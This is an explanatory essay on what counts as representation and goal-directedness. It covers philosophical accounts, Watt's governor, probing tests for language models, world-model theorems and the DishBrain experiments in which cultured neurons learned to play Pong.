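In a temperate climate, a tree adds about one ring a year, so anyone who cuts it down can count the rings to learn its age. The tree uses the wood to stand up and carry water, but nothing in it responds to the number of rings. The rings are therefore a record of its age for a forester but not for the tree.

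The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that even a state the system uses need not be a representation. He demands that calling a state a representation should explain something that calling it a cause does not. Pulling a gun's trigger, for example, moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge. The pin's movement reliably indicates that someone has pulled the trigger, and the gun depends on that movement, but we can explain how the gun works without saying that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey argues that many of the states that neuroscientists call representations fail his test, because all they do is respond reliably to a stimulus. A street map does better, because its lines are arranged like the streets, and that likeness explains why a driver can use it to plan a route that works.

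### What fixes the content, and what counts as an error

Many theories of representation start from information. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Smoke from a theatre's smoke machine therefore carries no information about a fire, not even false information. Since a representation can be wrong, a theory of representation has to add something to information.

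Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* describes how Dretske and another philosopher, Ruth Millikan, explain misrepresentation. For Dretske, a representation has the job of indicating something, as a fuel gauge has the job of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. If the needle sticks at "full", it no longer indicates the fuel level, but that is still its job, so it misrepresents an empty tank as full. The gauge got its job from its designers. Dretske used learning to explain how a system can have such a job in its own right, as when a rat learns to use a sound as a sign of food.

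Millikan explains what a state represents by looking at whatever uses the state. Suppose engineers build an alarm to detect radiation leaks. The alarm goes off several times by mistake, but no leak ever happens, so it never carries any information about one. Millikan holds that the alarm still represents leaks, because a leak would make the response to it appropriate.

Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas. On his account, a representation is an internal state that is related to the world, for example by correlation or similar structure. The system's internal processes use this relation to perform a task, and natural selection or learning explains why the system performs that task reliably.

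| Account | What fixes the content | What counts as an error | A simple system that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The condition that the state has the job of indicating | The state occurs without that condition | A fuel gauge, though its job comes from its makers |
| Millikan | The condition that has to hold for the user of the state to do its job in the normal way | The condition does not hold, even if it never has | A radiation alarm that has only given false alarms |
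| Shea | The relation to the world that explains how the system performs its task | The state does not fit the world in that way, which helps to explain a failure | A bacterium whose short memory of food concentrations guides its swimming |

The choice between accounts matters in practice because a state usually correlates with more than one thing it might represent. In 1959 researchers found cells in the frog's retina that fire faster when a small, blob-like shape moves across their field of view. If an experimenter dangles a pebble in front of the frog, the cells' response is an error if they represent bugs, but not if they represent small moving blobs. Bechtel prefers "bugs" because the frog responds to the signal in a way that suits catching bugs. He agrees with Millikan that what a state represents ultimately depends on how the system uses it, and he regards correlation as the main tool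 for finding candidates.

A mismatch with the world is an error in a state that reports how things are, but not in a state that represents a goal. If someone lights a candle under a thermostat in a cold room, its sensor wrongly registers a warm room. But if the dial is at 20 degrees and the room is at 15, the dial isn't mistaken, and the heater comes on to make the room match it. On Millikan's account, the content of a state that represents a goal is the condition that its user has the job of bringing about. Such a state could explain how a salmon can swim towards a stream that has dried up, since the state exists even if the stream doesn't.

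A system can represent its surroundings without representing its goal. The one-rule Pong player stores a number for the height of the ball and uses it to choose its moves, and a fault in reading the screen could make the number wrong. On any of the three accounts, the player can represent the ball, at least if the number's function can come from the programmer. But the player has no state that stands for hitting the ball or scoring, so looking for a representation of its surroundings doesn't show whether it has those goals.

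### Watt's governor

The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines is the standard hard case. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends swing outwards as the spindle speeds up. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so the valve partly closes when the engine runs too fast and opens when it runs too slowly.

At a steady speed, ignoring the weight of the arms themselves,

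cos θ = g / (Lω²),

where θ is the angle between each arm and the vertical, g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the length of the arm and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38 degrees at a speed of 5 and about 57 degrees at a speed of 6. Anyone who knows the formula can therefore work out the engine's speed from the angle.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that Watt's governor controls the engine's speed without representing it, and that minds might work similarly. He compared it with an imaginary governor run by a computer, which would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. Watt's governor doesn't work through separate steps like these.

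Van Gelder pointed out that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations, and he thought the word would add nothing to them. Bechtel replied that these explanations rely on the idea without using the word. The speed of a flywheel can't open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the speed into an angle that the linkage can use. An explanation for someone who didn't understand the governor would start with how the arms register the speed.

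Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between the angle and the speed would not make one a representation of the other. He added that the two don't correlate properly anyway, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel accepts that correlation is not enough, but the valve also uses the angle, as Watt designed it to. The lag means only that the angle is slightly wrong for a while, as representations can be.

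The argument van Gelder considered deepest was that the angle of the governor's arms and the speed of the engine continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. But one thing can represent another while also helping to change it. A speedometer represents a car's speed even though the driver adjusts her speed in response to it.

 

But Bechtel's reasoning seems to count too many things as representations. A trigger can't set off a cartridge directly either, and the firing pin turns the pull of a finger into a blow that can. If being a usable stand-in is enough, the pin represents the pull, which is the result Ramsey wanted to avoid. The possibility of error doesn't settle whether the governor's arms represent speed. If the belt that drives the spindle slips, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine races. Saying that the belt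 slipped and the arms dropped explains just as much as saying that the arms registered the wrong speed.

The governor therefore represents speed only in a very weak sense, if at all. It has no separate part that represents the target speed, because the dimensions of the arms and the linkage set that speed. Bechtel himself calls the arm angle a very low-level representation. He distinguishes it from the kind that long-range planning may need when the relevant objects are absent. Someone looking for keys she left on a train can't be responding to the keys, so there is much more reason to say that something in her represents them.

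### A test for artificial networks

Researchers can record and change every value inside an artificial network, which makes representation easier to test there than in a frog. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out three conditions for a pattern of internal activity to represent a property of the input. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as components that different theories can share, not as a complete definition.

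One of her examples is a language model that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb.

To test for information, the researcher trains a probe to tell from the activity whether a word is a noun or a verb, then tries it on new sentences. The information that the activity h carries about the property Z is

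I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activity is known. If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe whose average error, measured as cross-entropy, is 0.2 bits shows that at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activity carries at least 0.8 bits.

To test whether the network uses information about a property, the researcher alters the network's activity so that probes predict the property with less confidence, without changing other information. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits what was removed. For example, a model completing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular, both should move towards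 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the change has probably disturbed something else.

To test whether a network's mistake came from misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activity for "waltzes" so that the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving the rest unchanged. If the model then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, its mistake came at least partly from misrepresenting the word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its own list of conditions, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. The procedure is still useful because it can show why a network failed.

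A successful probe shows only that a network contains information. The network may not use that information, just as a tree may not use the number of its rings. The probe may also compute part of the result itself. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that complex probes can be more accurate but may infer features that the network doesn't use. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers have taken good probe results as evidence of several things, including the quality of the network's representations and how easily information can be extracted from them. A map that a probe decodes from a language model is therefore only a candidate representation until someone shows that the model uses it.

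Pong shows how a probe can mislead. Delfosse and colleagues' players largely ignored the ball and followed the opponent's paddle, whose height almost always matched the ball's. A probe for the ball's height could therefore succeed by picking up the paddle's height. Removing that information would also ruin the player's game, so the player might seem to pass the test for use as well. To find out which height the activity represents, the researcher needs moments when the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights.

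Real experiments can only approximate Harding's test. Nobody knows exactly how the later parts of a network use information from the earlier ones, so she suggests training several probes and checking that the change affects all of them. Researchers also can't check that every other property has stayed the same, so they have to choose which ones to check. They can also compare their change with random changes of the same size.

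### Whether good control requires a model

Some researchers have tried to show that nothing can control its surroundings well without a model of them, which would make representation unavoidable. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can act intelligently by responding to it directly.

The best-known argument for models is the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, built on Sommerhoff's analysis of goal-directed behaviour. A regulator R responds to events in a system S, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The theorem counts regulation as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which it measures by entropy:

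H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Suppose a room is naturally cold on half of all days and warm on the rest. Heating it on cold days and leaving it alone on warm ones always gives 20 degrees, so the entropy of the temperature is 0. Leaving it alone on a cold day gives 10 degrees, and heating it on a warm day gives 30. If the regulator chooses at random whether to heat, the room is at 20 degrees half the time, 10 degrees a quarter of the time and 30 degrees a quarter of the time, so the entropy is 1.5 bits.

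The theorem states that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event in the same way, so its response is a function of the event, R = h(S). If one of the best regulators sometimes responded to the same event in two ways that led to different outcomes, shifting probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would reduce the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator couldn't have been one of the best. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without doing any worse.

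This is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby call R a model of S because a function h maps events in S to R's actions. But h can be constant, so R can do the same thing whatever happens in S. Suppose a heater gets stuck on and holds a sealed room at exactly 40 degrees in all weather. The entropy of the room's temperature is 0, so by this measure the heater is a perfect regulator, and its one constant response counts as a model of the weather. The measure also doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the room at 40 degrees.

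Conant and Ashby noted that a needlessly complicated regulator can be just as successful without being a model, and that there are so many possible definitions of a model that choosing a suitable one could make almost any claim true. The most important limit is that h only records what the regulator does in response to each event. It doesn't predict what would happen if the regulator did something else. A lookup table for Pong is a model of the game in this sense, but nobody could use it to work out what would happen if the ball moved twice as fast.

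### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

More recent theorems use a stricter definition of a model and require much more of the agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term *world model* for many things, from video generators to learned simulators, and that such a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. In the theorems, a world model is an approximate description of what causes what, or of how likely each action is to lead to each result. An agent counts as having learned one if someone could recover the model from the agent's policy, whatever the agent's internal structure.

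Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes. The proof works by reading the model off the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain, and an experimenter can make it rain. The experimenter tells the agent that she will do so with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, a good agent switches its bet from "dry" to "rain" when

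q + (1 − q)p = ½.

If it switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. The experimenter can repeat this while holding the air pressure low. If low pressure causes rain, the switching point moves. If she only pushes down the needle of a barometer, the switching point should stay the same, even though a low needle normally goes with rain. With enough such changes, she can work out from the agent's choices both the probabilities and the causal links among everything that affects the agent's success.

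The theorem rests on demanding assumptions:

- The agent does well after every change in a very large set, which includes changes to any variable in the environment and random mixtures of those changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- Its decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its success, as a bet doesn't affect the weather.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

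The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments in which a cause makes no difference to the best choice. If the agent does slightly worse than the best possible, its choices reveal an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes would still need some knowledge of causes, but less.

The assumption about decisions rules out Pong, where each move affects what happens next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that deals with this kind of case. The theorem is about an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. The environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. For goals of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least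 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside.

The proof again relies on the point at which the agent switches from one option to the other. Suppose a robot's gripper drops a block on 32% of attempts. The experimenter tells the robot to try 19 times, and lets it succeed either by dropping the block at most r times or by dropping it more than r times. Its actions show which of the two it is pursuing. When r is small, a good agent aims for more than r drops, and when r is large, it aims for at most r. This robot should switch when r reaches 6, from which the experimenter can infer that the chance of a drop is roughly between 0.3 and 0.35. More attempts would narrow this range, and similar tests of other states and actions would fill in the rest of the model.

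If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the error in the recovered value is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3 and an agent achieves half the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.09 when n is 101 and 0.009 when n is 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it achieves that rate on very long goals. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still quite accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

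For agents that care only about the next step (n = 1), the formula sets no limit on the error, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. A mouse that makes one choice between left and right will go right whether the chance of finding cheese there is 0.7 or 0.9, so its choice doesn't show which.

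The theorem also doesn't show that narrow agents have a world model, however well they perform. The thermostat and the one-rule Pong player are narrow because each does one thing and can't accept a new goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to less general agents than the original proof required. But these agents still have to handle goals that offer a choice between two alternatives and may take many steps, which a thermostat can't do.

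Even for general agents, the theorem shows only that someone could work out a world model from the agent's policy. As Richens and colleagues make clear, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous lookup table listing a good action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions without any part that makes predictions. In Harding's terms, the theorem establishes information but not use. Still, the information differs from that in a tree's rings, because the choices that reveal it also make the agent successful.

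These results concern the agent's surroundings, not its goals. In the proof about general agents, the experimenter supplies each goal, and in the proof about causal models, she already knows what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent that meets the assumptions must have learned a lot about how its surroundings work, but the theorems can't show whether it has a goal when nobody has given it one.

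## Cultured neurons playing Pong

A *neuronal culture* is a group of living nerve cells grown in a dish, usually on a chip. A *multielectrode array* is a chip whose electrodes can both stimulate the cells and record their activity, so a computer can connect the culture to a game. The computer turns the cells' activity into moves and events in the game into electrical pulses. In 2022, Kagan and colleagues connected cultures to a simplified version of Pong this way.

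### Earlier cultures with simulated bodies

*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces such experiments to Steve Potter's team, who let a neuronal culture steer a simulated animal, or *animat*, and sent feedback to the cells as electrical stimulation. Another culture controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft.

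Some of the group's work used simulated neurons instead of living cells. In *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) trained a simulated network of 1,000 neurons with 50,000 connections. The network controlled an animat that had to reach a small circle in the middle of a larger one and stay there. Every five seconds, the network received three pulses that depended on which quarter of the large circle the animat was in, and its response to the last pulse determined the animat's next movement.

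If the animat moved outwards, a program trained the network by repeatedly stimulating two electrodes. For each quarter, the program chose from 660 combinations of electrode and timing, and it became more likely to reuse those that had helped. If the animat moved inwards, the network received random background stimulation, which kept its connections stable. The animat learned the task, and relearned it after the experimenters changed which inputs represented which locations.

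Bakkum, Chao and Potter also used these kinds of stimulation on living cultures. Yaron and colleagues report that the cultures learned to guide an animat to areas the experimenters had chosen.

In the simulation, the training program did much of the search for a solution by measuring the animat's progress and keeping the stimuli that improved it. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, the network and the program together might therefore count as an agent even if the network alone did not. In Kagan and colleagues' simpler arrangement, every hit had one fixed kind of consequence and every miss had another.

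### How DishBrain works

Kagan and colleagues called their system DishBrain. They used cells from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, of mouse embryos, and human neurons grown from stem cells. Each chip held roughly 800,000 to a million cells. The game had one paddle and no opponent, and the ball bounced off the other walls. It worked as follows:

1. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area of the chip signalled where the ball was. The choice of electrode gave its position along the paddle's line of movement. The pulse rate gave its distance, rising from 4 pulses per second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.
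2. Every 10 milliseconds, the computer counted the electrical spikes in two sets of "motor" areas. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
3. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same predictable stimulation together, at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. The rally then continued.
4. After a miss, the electrodes delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds. These pulses had twice the voltage of the others. After a four-second pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

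The sensory electrodes encoded the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is in effect the same error that the one-rule Pong player uses. To play well, the culture only had to move the paddle up when stimulated on one side of the sensory area and down when stimulated on the other. But nobody wired in these responses beforehand, and the cells lay at random relative to the motor areas.

The setup made two allowances for the cells. The computer adjusted the signal from each set of motor areas towards a common level, because a culture that was naturally more active on one side would otherwise have driven the paddle to the edge. The team had also chosen the layout of the motor areas using a pilot study, in which an algorithm switched between layouts from one rally to the next and favoured those that produced more hits. Every culture in the main experiment had the same layout.

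A better test of whether the cells were playing Pong than what their input could have stood for is whether their activity came to move the paddle towards the ball because of the results of earlier movements. The NESS (2022), a science blog, argues that Pong was only a metaphor for what the cells were doing, since the same pulses could have stood for many other things. But the network that Neuwirth and Riley trained also received only numbers, which a person could interpret in other ways.

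### The results

The main experiment had 399 sessions:

| Group | What controlled the paddle | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 9 cultures that received the game's signals | 101 |
| Human neurons | 11 cultures that received the game's signals | 138 |
| No cells | Electrical noise from 6 chips that held only the liquid used to feed cells | 80 |
| Rest | 20 living cultures that received no stimulation | 42 |
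| Simulation | Random noise generated by a computer | 38 |

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the following 15. Only the mouse and human cultures playing the game had significantly longer rallies later. They missed the first ball of a rally less often, and more of their rallies had more than three hits. In a separate test, kidney cells, which do not fire as neurons do, showed no improvement.

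The cultures still played badly. Their rallies averaged about one hit, so they missed about as many balls as they returned. A player that averages L hits per rally returns L/(L + 1) of the balls. An increase from 1 hit to 1.2 would therefore raise its success rate from 50% to about 55%.

The improvement was nevertheless fairly consistent. The paper reports test statistics of t = 6.15 for the mouse cultures and t = 10.44 for the human ones. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives average improvements of about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 73% of the mouse sessions and 81% of the human ones improved.

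In the first 5 minutes, the human cultures played below the level of chance and did worse than the mouse cultures, the chips without cells and the simulation. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the human cells may at first have been controlling the paddle in an unhelpful way or exploring. Because the human cultures started below chance, part of their improvement only brought them up to the level of random play. The later comparison, in which both the human and mouse cultures had longer rallies than every control group, is better evidence of learning.

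The statistical tests also treat every session as independent, although sessions with the same culture probably resemble one another. The 101 mouse sessions came from only 9 cultures, or about 11 sessions each. In the most extreme case, all of a culture's sessions would be alike, and the experiment would have only 9 independent results for mice and 11 for humans. The test statistics would then fall to about 1.8 for mice and 2.9 for humans. The usual significance thresholds would be 2.3 and 2.2, so only the human improvement would still be statistically significant. The real strength of the evidence is probably somewhere between this extreme case and the published figures.

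The human cultures slightly outperformed the mouse cultures in the later period, which Kagan and colleagues present as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. But the human cells came from only two cell lines. The team also began testing the mouse cultures after about 10 days and human cultures grown by the main method after about 80, so the difference in performance might be due to the cultures' age or preparation.

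The team found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

### Noise, silence and no feedback

A second experiment, with 486 sessions over three days, tested whether the consequences of hits and misses mattered. It compared three conditions:

- In the *stimulus* condition, hits and misses had the same consequences as before.
- In the *silent* condition, a miss stopped all stimulation for as long as the noise would have lasted, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. Hits no longer produced the predictable stimulation.
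- In the *no-feedback* condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle after a miss and carried on.

Kagan and colleagues compared the cultures' play with the same cultures' activity at rest. Only the cultures in the stimulus condition improved significantly during a session. These cultures also did best in the last 15 minutes, followed by those in the silent condition and then those without feedback.

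The cultures without feedback received information about the ball throughout but did not improve, so this information was not enough to produce learning. Kagan and colleagues call this condition an open loop. However, if the electrodes still gave the ball's position relative to the paddle, each paddle movement changed the next input, so the loop was not fully open. Hitting or missing the ball had no special consequence for these cultures.

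The silent condition helps to separate the effect of the noise from that of the interruption. Cultures in that condition received no bursts of random pulses, yet they did better than those whose game never stopped. An interruption followed by an unpredictable restart may therefore affect performance even without noise. But the cultures in the silent condition did not improve significantly over time, so their advantage is weaker evidence of learning than the result with noise.

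### Why random pulses might train a culture

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows what would act as a reward for a dish of neurons. Kagan and colleagues used the *free-energy principle* to choose the feedback. According to this theory, which is associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper, living systems act to keep their sensory input predictable.

The theory measures the *surprise* of an input o as −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the system's internal model assigns to o. If a culture has learned that every hit produces the same pattern, that pattern has a probability of 1 and a surprise of 0 bits. If the next pulse is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, its surprise is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

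A system usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its input. The theory therefore proposes that it reduces a related quantity, the *free energy*:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log p(o).

Here s stands for the hidden causes of the input, q(s) is the system's current guess about them, and p(s | o) is the best guess its model allows. D measures the difference between the two guesses and is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. A system can reduce F by improving its guess or by acting so that it receives inputs it expects. No guess about the ball makes random pulses predictable, so on this account a culture can only avoid them by hitting the ball.

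The team looked for signs of surprise in the cells by measuring the entropy, or unpredictability, of their firing. As the theory predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses. But it also rose after a miss followed by silence, and entropy per spike was higher after silence than after the random pulses. If entropy indicates the surprise that drives learning, the cells should have learned at least as much with silence as with random pulses, but they learned less.

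The adjustment for the number of spikes may also mislead. If the chance that a cell fires in a given moment falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the entropy falls from 0.72 bits to 0.47, but the entropy divided by the chance of a spike rises from 3.6 to 4.7. The adjusted measure could therefore suggest more surprise when a culture had merely become quieter. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the cells' entropy doesn't simply follow the unpredictability of the input, and they call their support for the theory inconclusive.

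### An explanation from synaptic plasticity

Neurons can also change without trying to avoid surprise, because their activity can strengthen or weaken the connections between them (*synaptic plasticity*). Kagan and colleagues suggest that the rapid, regular pulses after a hit could stabilise the connections, while the random pulses after a miss could disrupt them. Connections that happened to move the paddle to the ball would then last longer.

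A simple calculation shows how this could improve play. Suppose a culture has two possible patterns of connections, one that returns 60% of balls and another that returns 40%. A hit leaves the pattern alone, while a miss has a 10% chance of switching it to the other one. The better pattern then has a 4% chance of being replaced after each ball, and the worse pattern a 6% chance. In the long run, the culture has the better pattern 60% of the time and returns

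0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of balls.

If the culture changed patterns regardless of hits and misses, it would return 50% of balls. The improvement over that is small, like the one in the dish, and requires no prediction or record of what a hit leads to. The culture would behave much like *E. coli*, which keeps going while conditions improve and otherwise tries a new direction.

Other experiments make it plausible that feedback can shape cultures in this way, but they don't show that random pulses are always disruptive. Shahaf and Marom trained living cultures by repeatedly stimulating one electrode and stopping when a chosen part of the culture responded as they wanted. Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten repeated the procedure with rat neurons in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* (2010). It failed in some experiments, but on average the response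 improved, and the network's connections changed much more than after random stimulation or none. In the simulation by Chao and colleagues, random pulses helped preserve what the network had learned. Those pulses were a mild background, whereas DishBrain's random pulses had a higher voltage and were concentrated on eight electrodes, so the strength or pattern of the pulses may matter more than their randomness.

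DishBrain's two kinds of feedback differed in more than predictability. The stimulation after a miss had twice the voltage of the stimulation after a hit, a much lower pulse rate and forty times the duration. Kagan and colleagues chose a voltage for misses that they thought would force cells to fire. Any of these differences could have changed the connections between cells. A fairer test of the free-energy explanation would deliver the same slow, strong pulses after every miss, in a fixed order for some cultures and a random order for others. If only the random order trained the cultures, predictability would be a much more convincing explanation.

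Even that result might not apply to whole brains. A cortex has many types of cell arranged in specific layers and circuits. Separating the cells and growing them in a flat dish destroys most of that arrangement, which learning in a brain may depend on. People also often enjoy surprises, such as magic tricks, and don't spend their lives in dark, silent rooms where nothing unexpected happens. Defenders of the theory answer that animals expect to eat and explore, so staying in a dark room would surprise them. But the more "surprise" depends on what a creature expects of its life, the less obvious it is that a dish of neurons would avoid random pulses.

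The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, commenting for the Science Media Centre when the paper appeared, described the results as simple but scientifically important circuit responses. The plasticity explanation fits that description and makes fewer assumptions than the free-energy explanation. Both could be true, since a culture might reduce its free energy by changing its connections. To find out whether the free-energy theory adds anything, researchers need experiments where it predicts something that plasticity alone would not.

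### Later studies of the same system

Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023), in *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, analysed 308 sessions from 14 cultures to see whether activity was near a *critical* state, in which each active neuron triggers on average about one more, so that activity neither dies out nor spreads without limit. The cultures were closer to this state during play than at rest. Cultures closer to it tended to hit more balls, but the strongest correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance. Cultures near the critical state did not learn without feedback. Being near this state therefore seems to be a response to structured input, not a sign that the culture has a goal.

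According to Yaron and colleagues, Khajehnejad and others found that cultured neurons could learn faster than deep reinforcement-learning algorithms when both had little training data. With enough training, though, Neuwirth and Riley's artificial network often won, whereas the cultures in the 2022 experiment still averaged only about one hit per rally. Learning from fewer examples may make neurons useful for computing, but it doesn't show that they act in order to hit the ball.

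### The dispute over "sentience"

The 2022 paper's definition of sentience required only adaptive responses to sensory impressions. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 paper on whether machines could be conscious, interprets the team's use of the word as mere responsiveness, which need not involve experience.

In a summary for The Ethics Blog, Josepine Fernow writes that Balci and colleagues objected that the paper's terms misrepresented its findings. The critics also accused the team of exaggerating the work's relevance to medicine and society. They pointed out that journalists often rely on a paper's abstract and scientists repeat its claims in interviews, so an overstatement in the abstract can spread widely.

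Kagan and colleagues replied that work on the free-energy principle gives many ordinary words technical meanings. "Surprise" means how improbable an input is, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They had added a definition of "sentience" after comments on an earlier version of the paper. They noted that researchers had proposed at least 71 definitions of "intelligence", and suggested that papers like theirs should include glossaries. They accepted that their introduction had left out some earlier research that the critics identified.

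In another post on The Ethics Blog, the philosopher Pär Segerdahl argues that a technical concept of sentience has to take account of the word's ordinary use, or it stops being a concept of sentience. This seems right. The team could have reported that cultures adapted to feedback without using the word "sentience", and specialists would have learned just as much.

A later paper gave the term a stricter meaning. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, whose authors include Kagan, distinguish three kinds of behaviour:

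| Kind | How the system chooses an action | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | It responds to its present situation without predicting what its action will lead to | A thermostat |
| Sentient | It predicts the sensory consequences of its possible actions and compares them | An insect |
| Intentional | It also has an intended end state, and works backwards from it to choose its next step | A mammal |

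In their mathematical version, a sentient system chooses a course of action u with probability

P(u) = σ(−G),

where σ turns scores into probabilities. G is the free energy the system expects if it takes that course. It is high if the likely results differ from those the system prefers, or if they would tell it little about the state of the world. For an intentional system, the formula becomes

P(u) = σ(−G − H),

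where H penalises actions that would prevent the system from reaching its intended goal.

Friston and colleagues simulated agents that learned Pong by reducing free energy. When the team made the game harder, an agent without an intended end state failed, and planning backwards from a goal restored its performance. They conclude that neuronal cultures may show sentient behaviour but not intentional behaviour. In the ordinary sense of the words, this claims less than the 2022 paper, which described the cultures as goal-directed. The 2022 paper also refers to "externally defined goal-directed behavior", which suggests that the experimenters had the goal.

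Even the claim that the cultures are sentient in the stricter sense needs more evidence. A simulation that predicts consequences and plays like a culture shows only that prediction could produce such play. The two-pattern example above improves without predicting anything, so it would count as reactive.

Friston and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can't explain the cultures' behaviour because nobody can reward a neuronal network. But a reward in reinforcement learning is only a signal that changes later choices. Random pulses could do that by altering the connections between cells, whether or not the cells found the pulses unpleasant.

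### Which tests the cultures have passed

The December 2025 review *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* still describes the cultures as having acquired goal-directed behaviour. Whether the evidence supports that description depends on the test used.

The cultures pass a weak version of the persistence test. The ball could arrive from different directions, and after a few minutes they returned it slightly more often than the controls did. But nobody blocked their usual way of reaching the ball. Since several motor areas controlled the paddle, an experimenter could disconnect one during a session and see whether activity in the others compensated.

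An observer who assumed that the cultures had the goal of hitting the ball would predict their behaviour only a little better than chance. Suppose random play returned half the balls and a culture returned 55%. If the observer treated each ball as a single choice between hitting and missing, the culture's maximum entropy goal-directedness score would be less than 0.01 bits per ball. The behaviour itself therefore provides little evidence of that goal.

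The comparison of feedback types shows that the cultures' learning depended on the consequences of their play. The cells experienced the new consequences while they played and had time to change, so the comparison was not an outcome devaluation test. In a devaluation test, a culture would first learn the game. The experimenter would then stop the game and change the effect of the random pulses, perhaps by delivering them until the cells stopped responding strongly. Finally, the culture would play without feedback. If it had been hitting the ball to avoid the pulses, its play should get worse at once.

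This would be hard to do with DishBrain. The cultures didn't reliably keep what they had learned from one session to the next, and in early trials they did not survive more than about an hour and a half of testing. The experimenter would have to complete the training, the devaluation and the test within that time. It is also unclear how anyone would confirm that devaluing the pulses had worked, whereas Adams and Dickinson could check that their rats refused the food.

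No proper test of contingency degradation has been run on the cultures either. The no-feedback condition removed the special consequences altogether, whereas a proper test would make them equally likely after hits and misses. Researchers could do this by recording the feedback one culture received and playing it to another, whatever the second culture did. If both improved equally, the pulses would be improving play without teaching the cells anything about their own actions. Kagan and colleagues suggest future work on stimulation decoupled from the game.

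The 2022 experiments also did not reverse the controls. An experimenter could swap the two sets of motor areas halfway through a session, so that activity which had moved the paddle up now moved it down. Chao and colleagues' simulated network adapted to a comparable change in its inputs. If a living culture also adapted, the experimenter would still have to check whether it played correctly in situations it had not encountered since the swap.

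Some evidence concerns representation. Activity in the sensory and motor areas was more strongly correlated during play than at rest. *Repetitive training enhances the pattern recognition capability of cultured neural networks*, a 2025 study of mouse neurons, found that a simple classifier could identify from a culture's activity which of two stimulation patterns it had received. The cells' activity therefore carries information about their input, as Harding's first condition requires.

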